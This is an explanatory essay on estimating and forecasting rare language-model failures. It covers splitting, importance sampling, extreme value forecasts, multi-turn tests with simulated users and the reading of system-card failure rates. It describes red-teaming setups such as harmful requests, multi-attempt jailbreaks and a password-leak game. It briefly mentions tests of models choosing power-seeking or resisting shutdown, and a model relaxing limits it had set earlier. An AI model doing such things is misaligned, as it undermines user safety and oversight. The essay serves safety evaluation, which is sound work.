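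Splitting can give a less precise estimate than direct sampling, depending on how the software sorts unfinished replies. In the main test, a small model continued a children's story, and the failure was a toxic continuation, which had a probability of about 1 in 80,000. When the software sorted unfinished replies by how toxic they already were, splitting was only 0.38 times as efficient as direct sampling, because the first few words rarely show where the story is going. When it sorted them first by the model's internal activations and later by toxicity, splitting was about twice as efficient as direct sampling.

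A twofold gain is modest, and each run was still very imprecise. With a budget of 14,336 replies, the standard deviation across 40 runs was about one and a half times the probability itself. The importance sampling of Angell and colleagues did worse, as did the method from *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), which uses a learned guide to decide which unfinished replies to continue. The paper making the comparison gives no efficiency figure for either, but the same formula applied to their results gives about 0.6 and 0.5, so direct sampling would have beaten both on this prompt.

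Liu and colleagues also tested splitting on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 replies per estimate. For one request with a failure rate of about 2.6%, the standard deviation of the splitting estimates over five runs was 20% of the true rate, and direct sampling with the same budget would have given 19%. Splitting clearly helped only on a request that failed about 0.25% of the time, where its standard deviation was 27% of the true rate and direct sampling's would have been 62%. The theory predicts this, since direct sampling already measures common failures well.

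Splitting also lets testers score the same replies again if they later broaden their definition of a failure, because all the replies came from the original model. When Liu and colleagues broadened the definition of toxicity in another story, the rival methods' old samples gave estimates about 60% too low, while estimates from the best versions of splitting were within 2%.

### Small models and artificial inputs

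Work on very small probabilities in language models began with *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025), which studies the simpler problem of how often a random input makes a particular token the model's most likely next token. The model always outputs its most likely token, so only the input is random. For tiny models, researchers can check the estimates by running about 4.3 billion random inputs, but even then an event with a probability of 1 in a billion occurs only about four times.

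In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimate the probability that a model outputs a rare target token by applying splitting to activations rather than text. They measure how far the target token is from being the most likely token, keep the activations that bring it closest, make small random changes to copies of them, and repeat until the target token is the most likely. Their models had one, two or four layers, and the target probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion.

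Importance sampling over inputs often found no examples of the rarest events and returned zero. A method from Wu and Hilton that recombines parts of activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate probabilities. Splitting was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. It performed as well or better when Parulekar and Liu penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, and worse when they penalized underestimates heavily. For a serious failure, a somewhat high estimate is usually safer than a low one. A more basic problem is that the altered activations may not correspond to any text a user could write.

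Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use splitting without access to the tested model's internals, so they could include GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They convert random numbers into tokens to make artificial prompts, keep the prompts that produce the longest replies, and search for slight variations that produce even longer ones. With as few as 200 replies, they estimated how often such artificial prompts cause extremely long output. Reply length works well as a score for splitting because it can be measured for every reply, and a longer reply is always closer to the target. But people don't write prompts this way, and Eshra and colleagues say that their probabilities don't estimate how common extremely long output is in real use.

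### Rewriting a reply until it becomes extreme

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapted another method from physics. They studied how often a model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. Their software takes a finished continuation of 100 tokens, cuts it at a random point and has the model write the rest again. It then keeps either the old version or the new one, with a preference for extreme readability scores. In the long run, the continuations follow the distribution

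*p*(*x*) · e^(*b* · *φ*(*x*)) / *Z*

where *φ*(*x*) is the readability score, *b* sets the strength of the preference and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The researchers ran this at several strengths and combined the results to recover the original probabilities.

According to the lay summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, about 8 million generations were enough to study text that the model would write only once in a hundred trillion attempts. Much of this text was repetitive. For example, one story about a rhinoceros introduced a friend called "Trurururu" and went on repeating "ru" dozens of times. Seeing such failures can be as useful as knowing their probability, because a developer who sees the repetition could write a simple filter for repeated tokens.

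Nobody can check a probability of one in a hundred trillion by direct sampling. Dorman and colleagues compared their estimates with ones made using half as many steps. They concluded that some of the smallest estimates might still change substantially but were probably of the right order of magnitude. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events with known probabilities, it found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000. They think small rewrites have trouble reaching a failure that doesn't resemble any of the nearby texts. Readability changes gradually as the text changes, but a reply either contains the dangerous instructions or doesn't. Dorman and colleagues say that testers need a substitute score that varies smoothly for such all-or-nothing failures.

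### Proving that a failure is possible

All of these methods give estimates that could be too high or too low. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) instead gives a lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply to a prompt. The method treats all possible replies as a tree that branches at every token. It explores the most suspicious branches, multiplies the token probabilities along each path it finds to a harmful reply, and adds up the results. Unexplored branches can only add to this total, so the true probability must be at least as large.

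One test asked Llama 3.2 3B about making an explosive. At temperature 1, after the software had generated only 1,000 tokens, the lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply was about 4 in 10 million. Direct sampling with the same number of tokens found no harmful replies, which gave a Clopper–Pearson upper bound of 5.2%. The bounds differ by a factor of more than 100,000, so they leave the actual rate very uncertain. For Phi-4 on a similar request, the lower bound was about 2 in 100 trillion.

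A lower bound can prove that a model misses a safety target, but it cannot prove that the model meets one. It is also no more reliable than the definition of harm. In these two tests, a reply counted as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms, so a refusal that mentioned one of them would also have counted as harmful.

### From one reply to twenty turns

None of these tests included a conversation. The table shows what each of them did cover.

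| Source | Method | What the researchers tested | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Importance sampling | Single replies | Weights |
| Yang and colleagues | Importance sampling | Single outputs of two small models | Weights |
| Liu and colleagues | Splitting | Single replies | Activations, for the best results |
| Parulekar and Liu | Splitting | One token from tiny models | Activations |
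| Eshra and colleagues | Splitting | Single replies to artificial prompts | Replies only |
| Dorman and colleagues | Repeated rewriting | Continuations of 100 tokens | Replies only |
| Nazeri and colleagues | Tree search | Single replies of up to 128 tokens | Activations and token probabilities |

Angell and colleagues do give a formula for conversations, which they didn't test. A user simulator writes the user's messages and the altered model writes the replies. The weight of the whole conversation is the product of the weights of its replies:

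*w* = *w*₁ × *w*₂ × … × *w*ₙ

The simulator's messages don't appear in the weight because the same simulator would have written them with the same probabilities after the same history.

The formula is correct, but multiplying weights makes them vary enormously. Suppose that the logarithm of each turn's weight has a variance of 0.5, and that the turns are independent and the logarithms normally distributed. The variance of the logarithm of *w* is then 0.5*n*, and the relative variance of *w* is

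e^(0.5*n*) − 1

| Turns | Relative variance | Conversations needed for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 65 |
| 5 | 11 | 1,100 |
| 10 | 147 | 15,000 |
| 20 | 22,000 | 2.2 million |

The last column assumes that the altered model fails in every conversation, so real tests would need more conversations than it shows. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, direct sampling reaches a 10% relative error with about a million conversations. Over 20 turns, this importance sampling would need more than that, and it would need fewer conversations than direct sampling only for failures rarer than about 1 in 22,000.

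A log-weight variance of 0.5 per turn is only 0.001 per token in a 500-token reply, so the assumption is not pessimistic. The estimates would also tend to be too low, which is the dangerous direction. After 20 turns, half of the expected total comes from the 1 in 1,300 conversations with the largest weights. A test with 1,000 conversations has a 46% chance of including none of these, and its estimate would then average only half the true rate.

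Testers could limit the variance by altering the model in only a few turns. Replies from the original model have a weight of exactly 1, so altering two turns out of 20 would give a relative variance of about 1.7. This could work for a failure with a single decisive moment, such as the first time a model agrees to help with a weapon. It would work much less well for a delusion that the model reinforces a little at every turn, because altering the model strongly in two turns would mostly produce conversations unlike those in which it normally fails.

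### Splitting a conversation

Splitting avoids this multiplication because the tested model writes every reply. The estimate's error grows with the number of stages, but ideally each stage adds only a little. Conversations are also easy to copy because the model keeps nothing between turns. A tester can make ten copies of a conversation at turn 20 by sending the same history ten times, even if the model is available only through its developer's interface.

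It is hard to find a score that shows which conversations are heading toward failure. The perfect score would be the probability that a conversation will eventually fail, but Yang and colleagues point out that calculating it is as hard as the original problem. Before the first message, that probability is the failure rate the tester is trying to find.

For delusions, a judge could rate how far the model has gone along with the user, perhaps on the none-to-severe scale that Sharma and colleagues used for Claude.ai. Severe cases there often developed from milder ones, so the rating would probably help predict them. Other failures have fewer early signs. If half of a model's serious failures build up gradually and the other half come without any sign, splitting will mostly find the first half. As with failures A and B, most tests would then produce estimates of about half the true rate. The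 story experiment suggests that even gradual failures could be hard to recognize in the first few turns, when the visible text contains few signs of them.

Splitting also selects for the judge's mistakes, because it copies conversations that the judge wrongly rates as close to failure along with those that really are. People should therefore read the conversations that the judge flags at the end and remove the weight of any false alarms from the estimate. If nearly all the flagged conversations are false alarms, the tester will need to start again with a better judge.

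The user simulator is another source of chance. A failure that occurs in 1 of a million simulated conversations could come from an ordinary message and a one-in-a-million reply, or from a message that the simulator writes once in 1,000 conversations and a reply that follows such a message once in 1,000 times. Splitting can estimate the failure rate in both cases, as long as the copies also draw new user messages. But the estimate is for the model and the simulator together, so it can differ from the rate with real users. In the second case, if real people write that message in 1 of 50 conversations, the real failure rate is about 1 in 50,000.

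It can also end up testing very few users. In the ideal six-stage example, the last 100 or so runs descend from only about 30 of the original 1,000. That number would be even smaller if each original run began with a different persona, because some personas would be much closer to failure than others. The tester could repeat the procedure with new personas and compare the results, or apply splitting to each group of personas separately so that one extremely vulnerable persona doesn't crowd out the rest.

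Before using splitting on a failure too rare to observe directly, testers could try it on a more common one. If a failure occurs in 1 of 1,000 twenty-turn conversations, 100,000 ordinary conversations would contain about 100 failures and give the rate with a relative error of about 10%. If splitting repeatedly came close to that rate with a few thousand conversations, testers would have some reason to trust the score used for splitting. The rarer failure might still develop differently, so testers should also read the conversations where it occurs and check whether it passes through the same stages.

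## Forecasting from a small test to full deployment

A tester might measure the elicitation probability of 1,000 prompts, but people will send a hundred million after release, and the riskiest of those are probably riskier than any in the test. Hydrologists have a similar problem when they use fifty years of river records to estimate the height of a thousand-year flood. They solve it with extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. In February 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic applied this theory to language models in *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*.

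### Extending a line through the riskiest prompts

The method starts with a random sample of prompts and each prompt's elicitation probability, *p*. One reply per prompt might show only that nothing failed, whereas *p* shows how close each prompt came to causing a failure. The researchers convert *p* into a score, using natural logarithms:

*ψ* = −log(−log *p*)

A higher score means a riskier prompt. Scores can take any value, so a line through them can be extended indefinitely without implying a probability above 1.

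Next comes each score's survival, *S*, which is the share of prompts that score higher. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest score gets a survival of about 1 in 1,000, the second highest about 2 in 1,000, and so on. Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

log *S* = *aψ* + *b*

The slope *a* is negative because high scores are rare. Setting *S* to 1/*n* and solving for the score gives *Q*(*n*), the score that one prompt in *n* exceeds:

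*Q*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*

(The last equation in the paper has a minus sign before *b*, which appears to be a misprint.)

Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts have a *p* of at least 1 in a million, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have a *p* of at least 1 in 10,000. Between those two points, −log *p* shrinks by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the trend continues in a straight line, −log *p* shrinks by a third of its current value with each further tenfold step in rarity.

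| Riskiest share of prompts | −log *p* | Score | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 13.8 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | −1.00 | 6.5% |

The line here has *a* = −5.68 and *b* = −19.5. The misprinted sign would change the forecast for 1 in 100,000 from 1.7% to 99.6%.

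The straight line is an assumption. Extreme value theory shows that, under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of a large sample approaches one of three families. In one of them, the Gumbel family, log *S* is close to a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues argue informally for this family by analogy with how a model's errors shrink during training, but their main evidence is that the forecasts often work.

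### Three quantities to forecast

The worst-query risk is the highest *p* among *n* prompts. The forecast converts *Q*(*n*) back into a probability, which gives 1.7% for 100,000 prompts in the example. The actual maximum depends on which prompts people send, and it exceeds the forecast about 63% of the time, even when *Q*(*n*) is known exactly.

The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose *p* is above some threshold. In the example, about 1 prompt in 51,000 has a *p* above 1%. This measure is useful for finding prompts that cause the failure routinely rather than by chance.

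The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when each of the *n* prompts receives one reply:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

For the 100,000 prompts in the example, the aggregate risk is about 12%, assuming that the same line also describes the less risky prompts. That is about seven times the worst-query risk, because the tiny probabilities of thousands of prompts add up. At the scale of a popular chatbot, the aggregate risk of almost any failure is close to 100%, so the expected number of failures, *n* times the average *p*, is more informative.

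### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main tests, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They defined *p* as the probability that the tested model would answer a prompt with one specific sentence containing key information. They could calculate this from token probabilities without sampling any replies. The tested models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not yet been trained as assistants. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest *p* among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecasts with the actual maximum.

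Anthropic reports that when it forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. The other 28% must therefore have been wrong by at least about 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A developer who makes only one forecast for one failure can't tell whether it is among that 28%.

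The researchers compared their method with a simpler one, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. They call the simpler method log-normal because it treats −log *p* as log-normally distributed. The bell curve's average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous error, in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the line. The difference was largest for behaviour frequency, where the line's average error was 0.8 orders of magnitude and the bell curve's was 3.7. Most prompts in a test are harmless, so a curve fitted to all of them describes the few harmful ones poorly.

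The probability of one exact sentence is a narrow measure, since a model can give the same instructions in many different words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 replies to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a key term. A developer would most want a warning when no prompt in the test has a *p* above 50% but some prompt in the larger set does. The forecasts correctly predicted 75% of these cases.

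The method also worked on a milder kind of misbehaviour. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different system prompts, the instructions a company writes to set up its assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about topics like gaining power or resisting shutdown. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell curve.

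None of these forecasts covered more than a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, because checking a longer one would have required millions or billions of prompts. Going from 1,000 test prompts to 100 million is a 100,000-fold increase. Jones and colleagues point out that this is only slightly farther on a logarithmic plot, but the line could bend or a new kind of prompt could appear anywhere in that distance. They also drew the test prompts and the "deployment" prompts from the same source, so their results don't show how well the forecasts work when users differ from those in the test.

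### Why forecasts usually run high

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) breaks the forecast's error into parts. One part, noise from ranking a small sample, usually makes the forecast too high. The method treats the riskiest prompt in a test of 1,000 as a 1-in-1,000 prompt, but the tester may have drawn a 1-in-5,000 one. On a logarithmic scale, the top prompt is on average rarer than its rank implies. The forecast line therefore assigns too much risk to fairly common prompts and rises too quickly.

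This bias grows as the forecast extends further. Schwarzer and Niekum calculate that, in the worked example, forecasts from 1,000 prompts to 100,000 would average about 6%, measured on the score scale, when the true figure is 1.7%. This would happen even if the scores followed a perfectly straight line. A different formula for converting ranks into survival can remove the bias, but forecasts would still scatter around the right answer because each depends on only ten scores.

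Another part of the error comes from curvature. The forecast is too high if the risk of the rarest prompts rises more slowly than the line, and too low if it rises faster. Fitting the line to 50 scores instead of 10 reduces the noise but makes curvature a bigger problem, because the line covers a wider range of prompts.

### When the test misses a dangerous group

A far more serious error occurs when deployment includes a rare kind of dangerous input that the test happens to lack. Suppose 1 prompt in 10,000 uses a jailbreak that works 20% of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of including none of these, and in that case the worked example's forecast for 100,000 prompts would still be 1.7%. But those 100,000 prompts would include about ten with the jailbreak, and about two would succeed.

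In general, if a group makes up a share *ε* of all inputs, the probability that a test of *M* inputs misses it while a deployment of *N* inputs includes it is

(1 − *ε*)^*M* × [1 − (1 − *ε*)^*N*]

The probability that a group is absent from the test but appears in deployment is close to 1 when the group is rare relative to the size of the test but common relative to the size of the deployment. The larger the deployment is relative to the test, the more groups can meet both conditions.

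Fitting a more sophisticated curve doesn't help, because the scores contain no information about the missing group. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones, no forecast based only on common inputs can predict the rare scores. A tester's ten scores could lie on a perfect line and the forecast could still be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

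Forecasts can be too low on real prompts as well. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts from WildChat that its creators had marked as toxic, and scored each by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to only 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60.

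Whether a forecast is too high or too low depends on what the tester measures. An earlier version of the paper also examined other scores on WildChat, such as the length of the model's reply, and most of those forecasts were too high. This is probably because those scores approach a ceiling, so the forecast line keeps rising after the real scores level off. Developers therefore cannot rely on the usual bias towards overprediction as a safety margin.

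Angell and colleagues also forecast risk for unseen prompts. From a set of 7,725 reworded harmful requests, they used their importance-sampling estimates for a random 30% to predict the worst-case risk among the other 70%. The forecasts were close, but the random split put rewordings of nearly every request in both groups, so the experiment could not test how accurate forecasts are when a whole kind of request is missing from the test.

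### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make the simple forecast accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

A model can also become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous. In one experiment, the squared error of the forecast fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore uses only adjustments that would lower a prompt's risk score.

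The researchers tested this with a password game, in which a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, has to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were unusually strong attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. With new passwords, training reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for ordinary safety training on the same prompts. Both methods also made the password far less likely to leak.

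The training achieves part of this improvement by narrowing the range of scores, which makes them easier to forecast. A gentler version limits this narrowing and changes the model as little as possible. On the toxic WildChat prompts, it reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts, while the model still answered ordinary questions normally. An earlier attempt on the same kind of prompts had ruined the model's replies.

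The results are promising, but the largest model trained had 8 billion parameters, and the new test sets contained the same kinds of prompts as the training sets. Training also requires risk scores for a deployment-sized set of inputs. For a long conversation, each score could take hundreds of simulated conversations to measure, so the method would require an extremely large amount of computation. A model trained on known kinds of attack might still fail unpredictably on a kind its developers hadn't thought of.

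### From prompts to conversations

None of these forecasts involved conversations, so a tester must choose what replaces the prompt. The simplest choice is a fixed conversation history, with *p* as the probability that the model's next reply fails. A developer with logs could take the replayed histories that Williams and colleagues used, sample each one many times instead of once, and extend the line to the number of turns expected after release. This would help with failures too rare to appear in an ordinary replay. As with any replay, though, the forecast would leave out any danger the new model creates by steering conversations differently.

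Alternatively, the input can be everything the model doesn't control. In a test with simulated users, that means the persona, the situation and the planned length of the conversation. Then *p* is the probability that a conversation with that persona contains a failure, and *n* is the number of conversations. This is closer to what a developer wants to know, but *p* is much harder to measure because each estimate requires many whole conversations.

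Suppose a tester runs 100 conversations with each of 1,000 personas. Most personas with a *p* well below 1% will produce no failures, and an estimate of zero has a score of minus infinity, which the tester can't plot. The method needs at least ten personas with a measurable *p*. For rare failures, the tester would have to estimate each persona's *p* with splitting or a similar method.

Luck also distorts the highest estimates. If every persona had a true *p* of exactly 1%, about three of the 1,000 would produce five or more failures in their 100 conversations. A line fitted to the top ten estimates would rise steeply and forecast much worse personas at deployment scale, although none existed. To avoid this, the tester can use one set of conversations to find the riskiest personas and a fresh set to measure their *p*.

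### Rare users and untested lengths

In conversations, the group that a small test misses is likely to be a type of user. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 users has about a 50% chance of including none of them, while a million users would include about 700. If these are the users whose delusions a model is most likely to affirm, a forecast from the smaller sample would often be based entirely on people at little risk.

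A test with simulated users can also miss a group if none of the personas represent it. Eshra and colleagues found that their estimates of rare failures varied substantially with the distribution of artificial prompts, and they treat each estimate as describing the model and that distribution together. Similarly, a forecast based on 1,000 personas written by one language model applies only to users like those personas.

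A test that stops every conversation at turn 50 can't include a 200-turn conversation, however many conversations the tester runs. A line fitted to its results can at best forecast the riskiest 50-turn conversation in a larger sample. Extending that line to more conversations is a separate step from extending a hazard curve to more turns, and a developer who needs to do both has to justify each one.

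Testers can greatly reduce how far they have to extrapolate for the user groups they know of by deliberately sampling each group and forecasting its failures separately. Suppose a service expects 100 million conversations, and 0.07% of them, or 70,000, will be with users who show signs of psychosis or mania. With a test of 1,000 conversations with random users, testers would have to extrapolate to 100,000 times as many conversations. With a test of 1,000 conversations with users from that group, they would have to extrapolate to only 70 times as many, which is within the range that Jones and colleagues checked. They can then add up the expected failures from each group.

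The same approach works for length, with separate forecasts for conversations of 10, 50 and 200 turns. But this requires knowing roughly how common each group and length will be, and it still leaves out groups that nobody has identified.

### What would validate a forecast

The most basic check is to repeat what Jones and colleagues did, using whole conversations and a failure common enough to measure directly. A tester could use 1,000 personas to forecast the result for 100,000, then run the 100,000 and compare the actual result with the forecast. Repeating this with many different sets of 1,000 would show how much the forecast depends on which ten personas happened to score highest. If the forecasts vary by a factor of 100, a single forecast is of little use.

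A more demanding test would be to remove a known group. For example, the tester could take out every persona with signs of psychosis, make a forecast from the rest, and compare it with the result when those personas are included. Repeating this with other groups, and with the longest conversations, would give a rough idea of how much an unknown group could matter. If one in five of these removals made the forecast too low by a factor of 30 or more, the developer should allow for an error of that size from a group the test missed.

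Only data from real use can show whether the simulated users are realistic. Evaluators should record the forecast first, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the results. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that OpenAI did this for GPT-5.4, fixing its replay-based estimates before its researchers could look at real usage data. That exercise tested estimates of average failure rates, so a forecast of the worst cases would need a separate test.

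The worst-query risk is hard to check against real conversations, because each one happens only once and shows whether the model failed, not how likely it was to fail. The expected number of failures is easier to check. If a developer forecasts 20 serious failures in the first ten million conversations and a careful search finds 300, the forecast was far too low, and reading those 300 conversations may show which group the test missed.

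## Reporting a failure rate and checking it after release

Testers also have to describe their result to people who weren't involved, such as the managers deciding on a release or a regulator. These readers can learn very little from "The model was safe in 99% of cases", because the 99% could refer to replies or to whole conversations, to paid volunteers or to people in a crisis, and to the model alone or to a product with several safeguards around it. Readers need eight pieces of information to interpret a failure rate.

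| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Definition of a failure, with borderline examples | One team may count any clumsy remark, another only instructions for suicide |
| Exposure | An independent 1% risk per reply means that 63% of 100-turn conversations fail |
| Range of conversation lengths | An average of 10 turns doesn't show whether any conversation reached 200 |
| Source of the users | Real users, simulated users and deliberately hard cases produce different rates |
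| Judge's error rates | At 1 failure in 1,000, a false-alarm rate of 1% gives ten false alarms per failure |
| Number of independent conversations | Ten conversations with one persona provide less information than one each with ten |
| Interval | "No failures" allows a rate of 6% after 50 conversations and 0.1% after 3,000 |
| Model version and active safeguards | Changing only the system prompt can change the result greatly |

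### Improvements without a starting point

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that updates to ChatGPT had improved its safe responses by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. That could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, or from 60% to 90%. The model would still fail to give the intended safe response 40% of the time in the first case and 10% of the time in the second.

The share of safe responses can't exceed 100%, so the earlier model's share was at most 67% if the 50% gain is relative, or at most 50% if OpenAI meant percentage points. Either way, the earlier model failed at least a third of the time on this test. The 16% gain for conversations about harming others allows a starting share as high as 86%. These figures support the claim that the updates helped with OpenAI's own difficult cases, but they can't be converted into a failure rate for ChatGPT.

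OpenAI gave more detail in October 2025, when it measured an update to GPT-5 in three ways. The table shows how much each measure of undesired responses fell. The percentages in the first column come from OpenAI's published before-and-after scores.

| Subject | Automated test, compared with earlier GPT-5 | Real traffic, compared with earlier GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
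| Psychosis, mania and similar | 89% (from 73% to 8%) | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% (from 23% to 9%) | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% (from 50% to 3%) | 80% | 42% |

A company could truthfully advertise the update's effect on the first subject as 89%, 65% or 39%. The measures used different conversations and judges, and the clinicians also compared the update with a different older model. The clinicians rated between 507 and 677 cases for each subject and agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, so a small difference between two models could easily come from the choice of raters.

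In the same announcement, OpenAI reports over 95% reliability in difficult long conversations, but it doesn't state how many conversations it ran, how long they were, or whether the 95% refers to replies or whole conversations. If each reply independently had a 95% chance of being safe, about 36% of 20-turn conversations would be free of failures. The figure is evidence that the model usually behaved well in a hard test, but a reader can't convert it into a failure rate per conversation.

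### Multi-turn results in system cards

A system card is a developer's description of a new model and its safety tests. Anthropic's September 2026 card covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. In it, Anthropic reports the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout. Anthropic's experts specify a user's character, aims and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 plays that user. The table compares these results with those for single requests.

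| Test | API, no system prompt | Claude.ai system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, single requests | 99.3% | 100% |
| Self-harm, conversations | 60% (± 14%) | 94% (± 7%) |
| Child safety, single requests | 99.9% | 99.98% |
| Child safety, conversations | 84% (± 6%) | 100% |

The gap between 99.3% and 60% is another reason not to rely on tests of single requests. But the two tests use different standards, and the simulated users try to steer the model towards harm. Anthropic's reviewers also found that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the conversation.

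The 60% doesn't mean that 40% of the conversations were grave failures. One weakness the reviewers describe is that the model acknowledged that self-harm can bring relief, though it consistently did so in responses that discouraged self-harm and directed the user to human support. Anthropic still considers these statements undesirable, and a developer may well want to count them, but measuring the rate of dangerous instructions requires a separate count.

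The improvement to 94% comes from the system prompt that Anthropic uses on its own website. The 60% is more relevant to an outside company that builds a counselling app on the API without comparable instructions. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* explains that tests without the system prompt give a clearer view of the model's underlying tendencies. Neither column includes the real-time monitoring that Anthropic adds in production.

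A reported margin of error gives a rough idea of how many conversations a test used. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes a test about elections with 12 scenarios, each run ten times. Claude Fable 5 behaved appropriately in 88% of the conversations, with a margin of 6 points. The usual formula for a 95% interval gives the same margin for 120 independent conversations. But ten runs of one scenario are not fully independent. If the correlation between them were 0.3, the 120 conversations would provide as much information as about 32 independent ones, and the margin would be 11 points.

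By the same formula, the self-harm results are consistent with a test of about 50 conversations, about three of which failed on Claude.ai. The exact 95% interval for that failure rate is roughly 1% to 17%. The child-safety score of 100% is reported without a margin, but it doesn't imply a failure rate of zero. The API margin suggests a test of about 150 conversations, and even with no failures in that many, the true rate could be as high as about 2%.

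Small changes to a test can also affect the score. Claude Fable 5 scored 96% on self-harm conversations on Claude.ai in the July card and 100% in the September card. The test has about 50 conversations, so the gap is about two conversations. Anthropic attributes such differences to routine updates of its evaluations. A report should therefore identify the versions of both the test and the model.

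OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT, reports a different quantity, the share of the model's messages that complied with policy in long conversations with adversarial simulated users. For self-harm, the share fell from 96.7% for the previous default model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the failure rate per message tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%.

These percentages can't be compared with Anthropic's. If every conversation had 20 replies, a failure rate of 9.9% per message could mean that about 10% of conversations failed on every reply, or that every conversation failed about twice. If failures were independent, 88% of conversations would contain at least one. OpenAI already judges every message in these tests, so it could also publish the percentage of conversations with at least one failure.

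OpenAI didn't see an increase in bad responses when it tried GPT-5.6 Sol with real users, and it says it will investigate why this differs from the result with simulated users. The simulated users may have been much more hostile than real ones, which would make the online result more relevant to the public. However, the card doesn't give the number of online conversations or the smallest increase the experiment could have detected, so readers can't tell whether the result is strong evidence against an increase or the test was too small to detect one.

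A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported significant gains in conversations where typically no single message reveals the user's harmful intent. Pattern-only failures require this kind of test. But as with OpenAI's other hard test sets, the error rates don't represent average traffic. In another test, an attacker makes several attempts over multiple turns, and the model passes only if it withstands all of them. A model that resists 99% of independent attempts would pass 99% of the time if the attacker gets one attempt, but only 37% of the time if the attacker gets 100. Reports of this kind of test therefore need to state how many attempts the attacker gets.

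The card's change log is a good example for other developers. OpenAI corrected the scores on a health benchmark 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the test. It also added a warning to the alignment section that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### A worked example

Suppose a service handles two million long conversations a month and can tolerate two grave failures among them, a rate of one in a million. Before release, testers run 6,000 independent conversations and find no grave failures. By the 3/*n* rule, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 2,000, which would mean 1,000 grave failures a month.

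A useful report of this test might read:

> The service ran 6,000 conversations of 50 to 200 turns with version 4.1 of its model, using the production system prompt but no live monitor. Each conversation had a different simulated user. A grave failure was any reply that gave instructions for suicide or violence, or urged a user to act on a delusion. The judge caught 90 of 100 planted failures. People reviewed all 40 conversations it flagged and confirmed no grave failures. With 95% confidence, the failure rate with these simulated users is below about 1 in 1,800. A rate of 1 in 1,800 would mean 1,100 failures a month.

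The bound rises from 1,000 to 1,100 because the judge misses a tenth of planted failures. To keep the arithmetic simple, the rest of the example assumes the judge misses none.

The upper bound is 500 times the target, and reducing it to the target by ordinary testing would take three million conversations without a failure. The table shows how other kinds of evidence could narrow the range and what testers must assume to use each kind.

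| Evidence | Plausible failures a month | Added assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 clean conversations | 0 to 1,000 | Simulated users behave like real ones |
| 6,000 more with users in a crisis, also clean | 0 to 30 | Other users face at most a hundredth of the risk |
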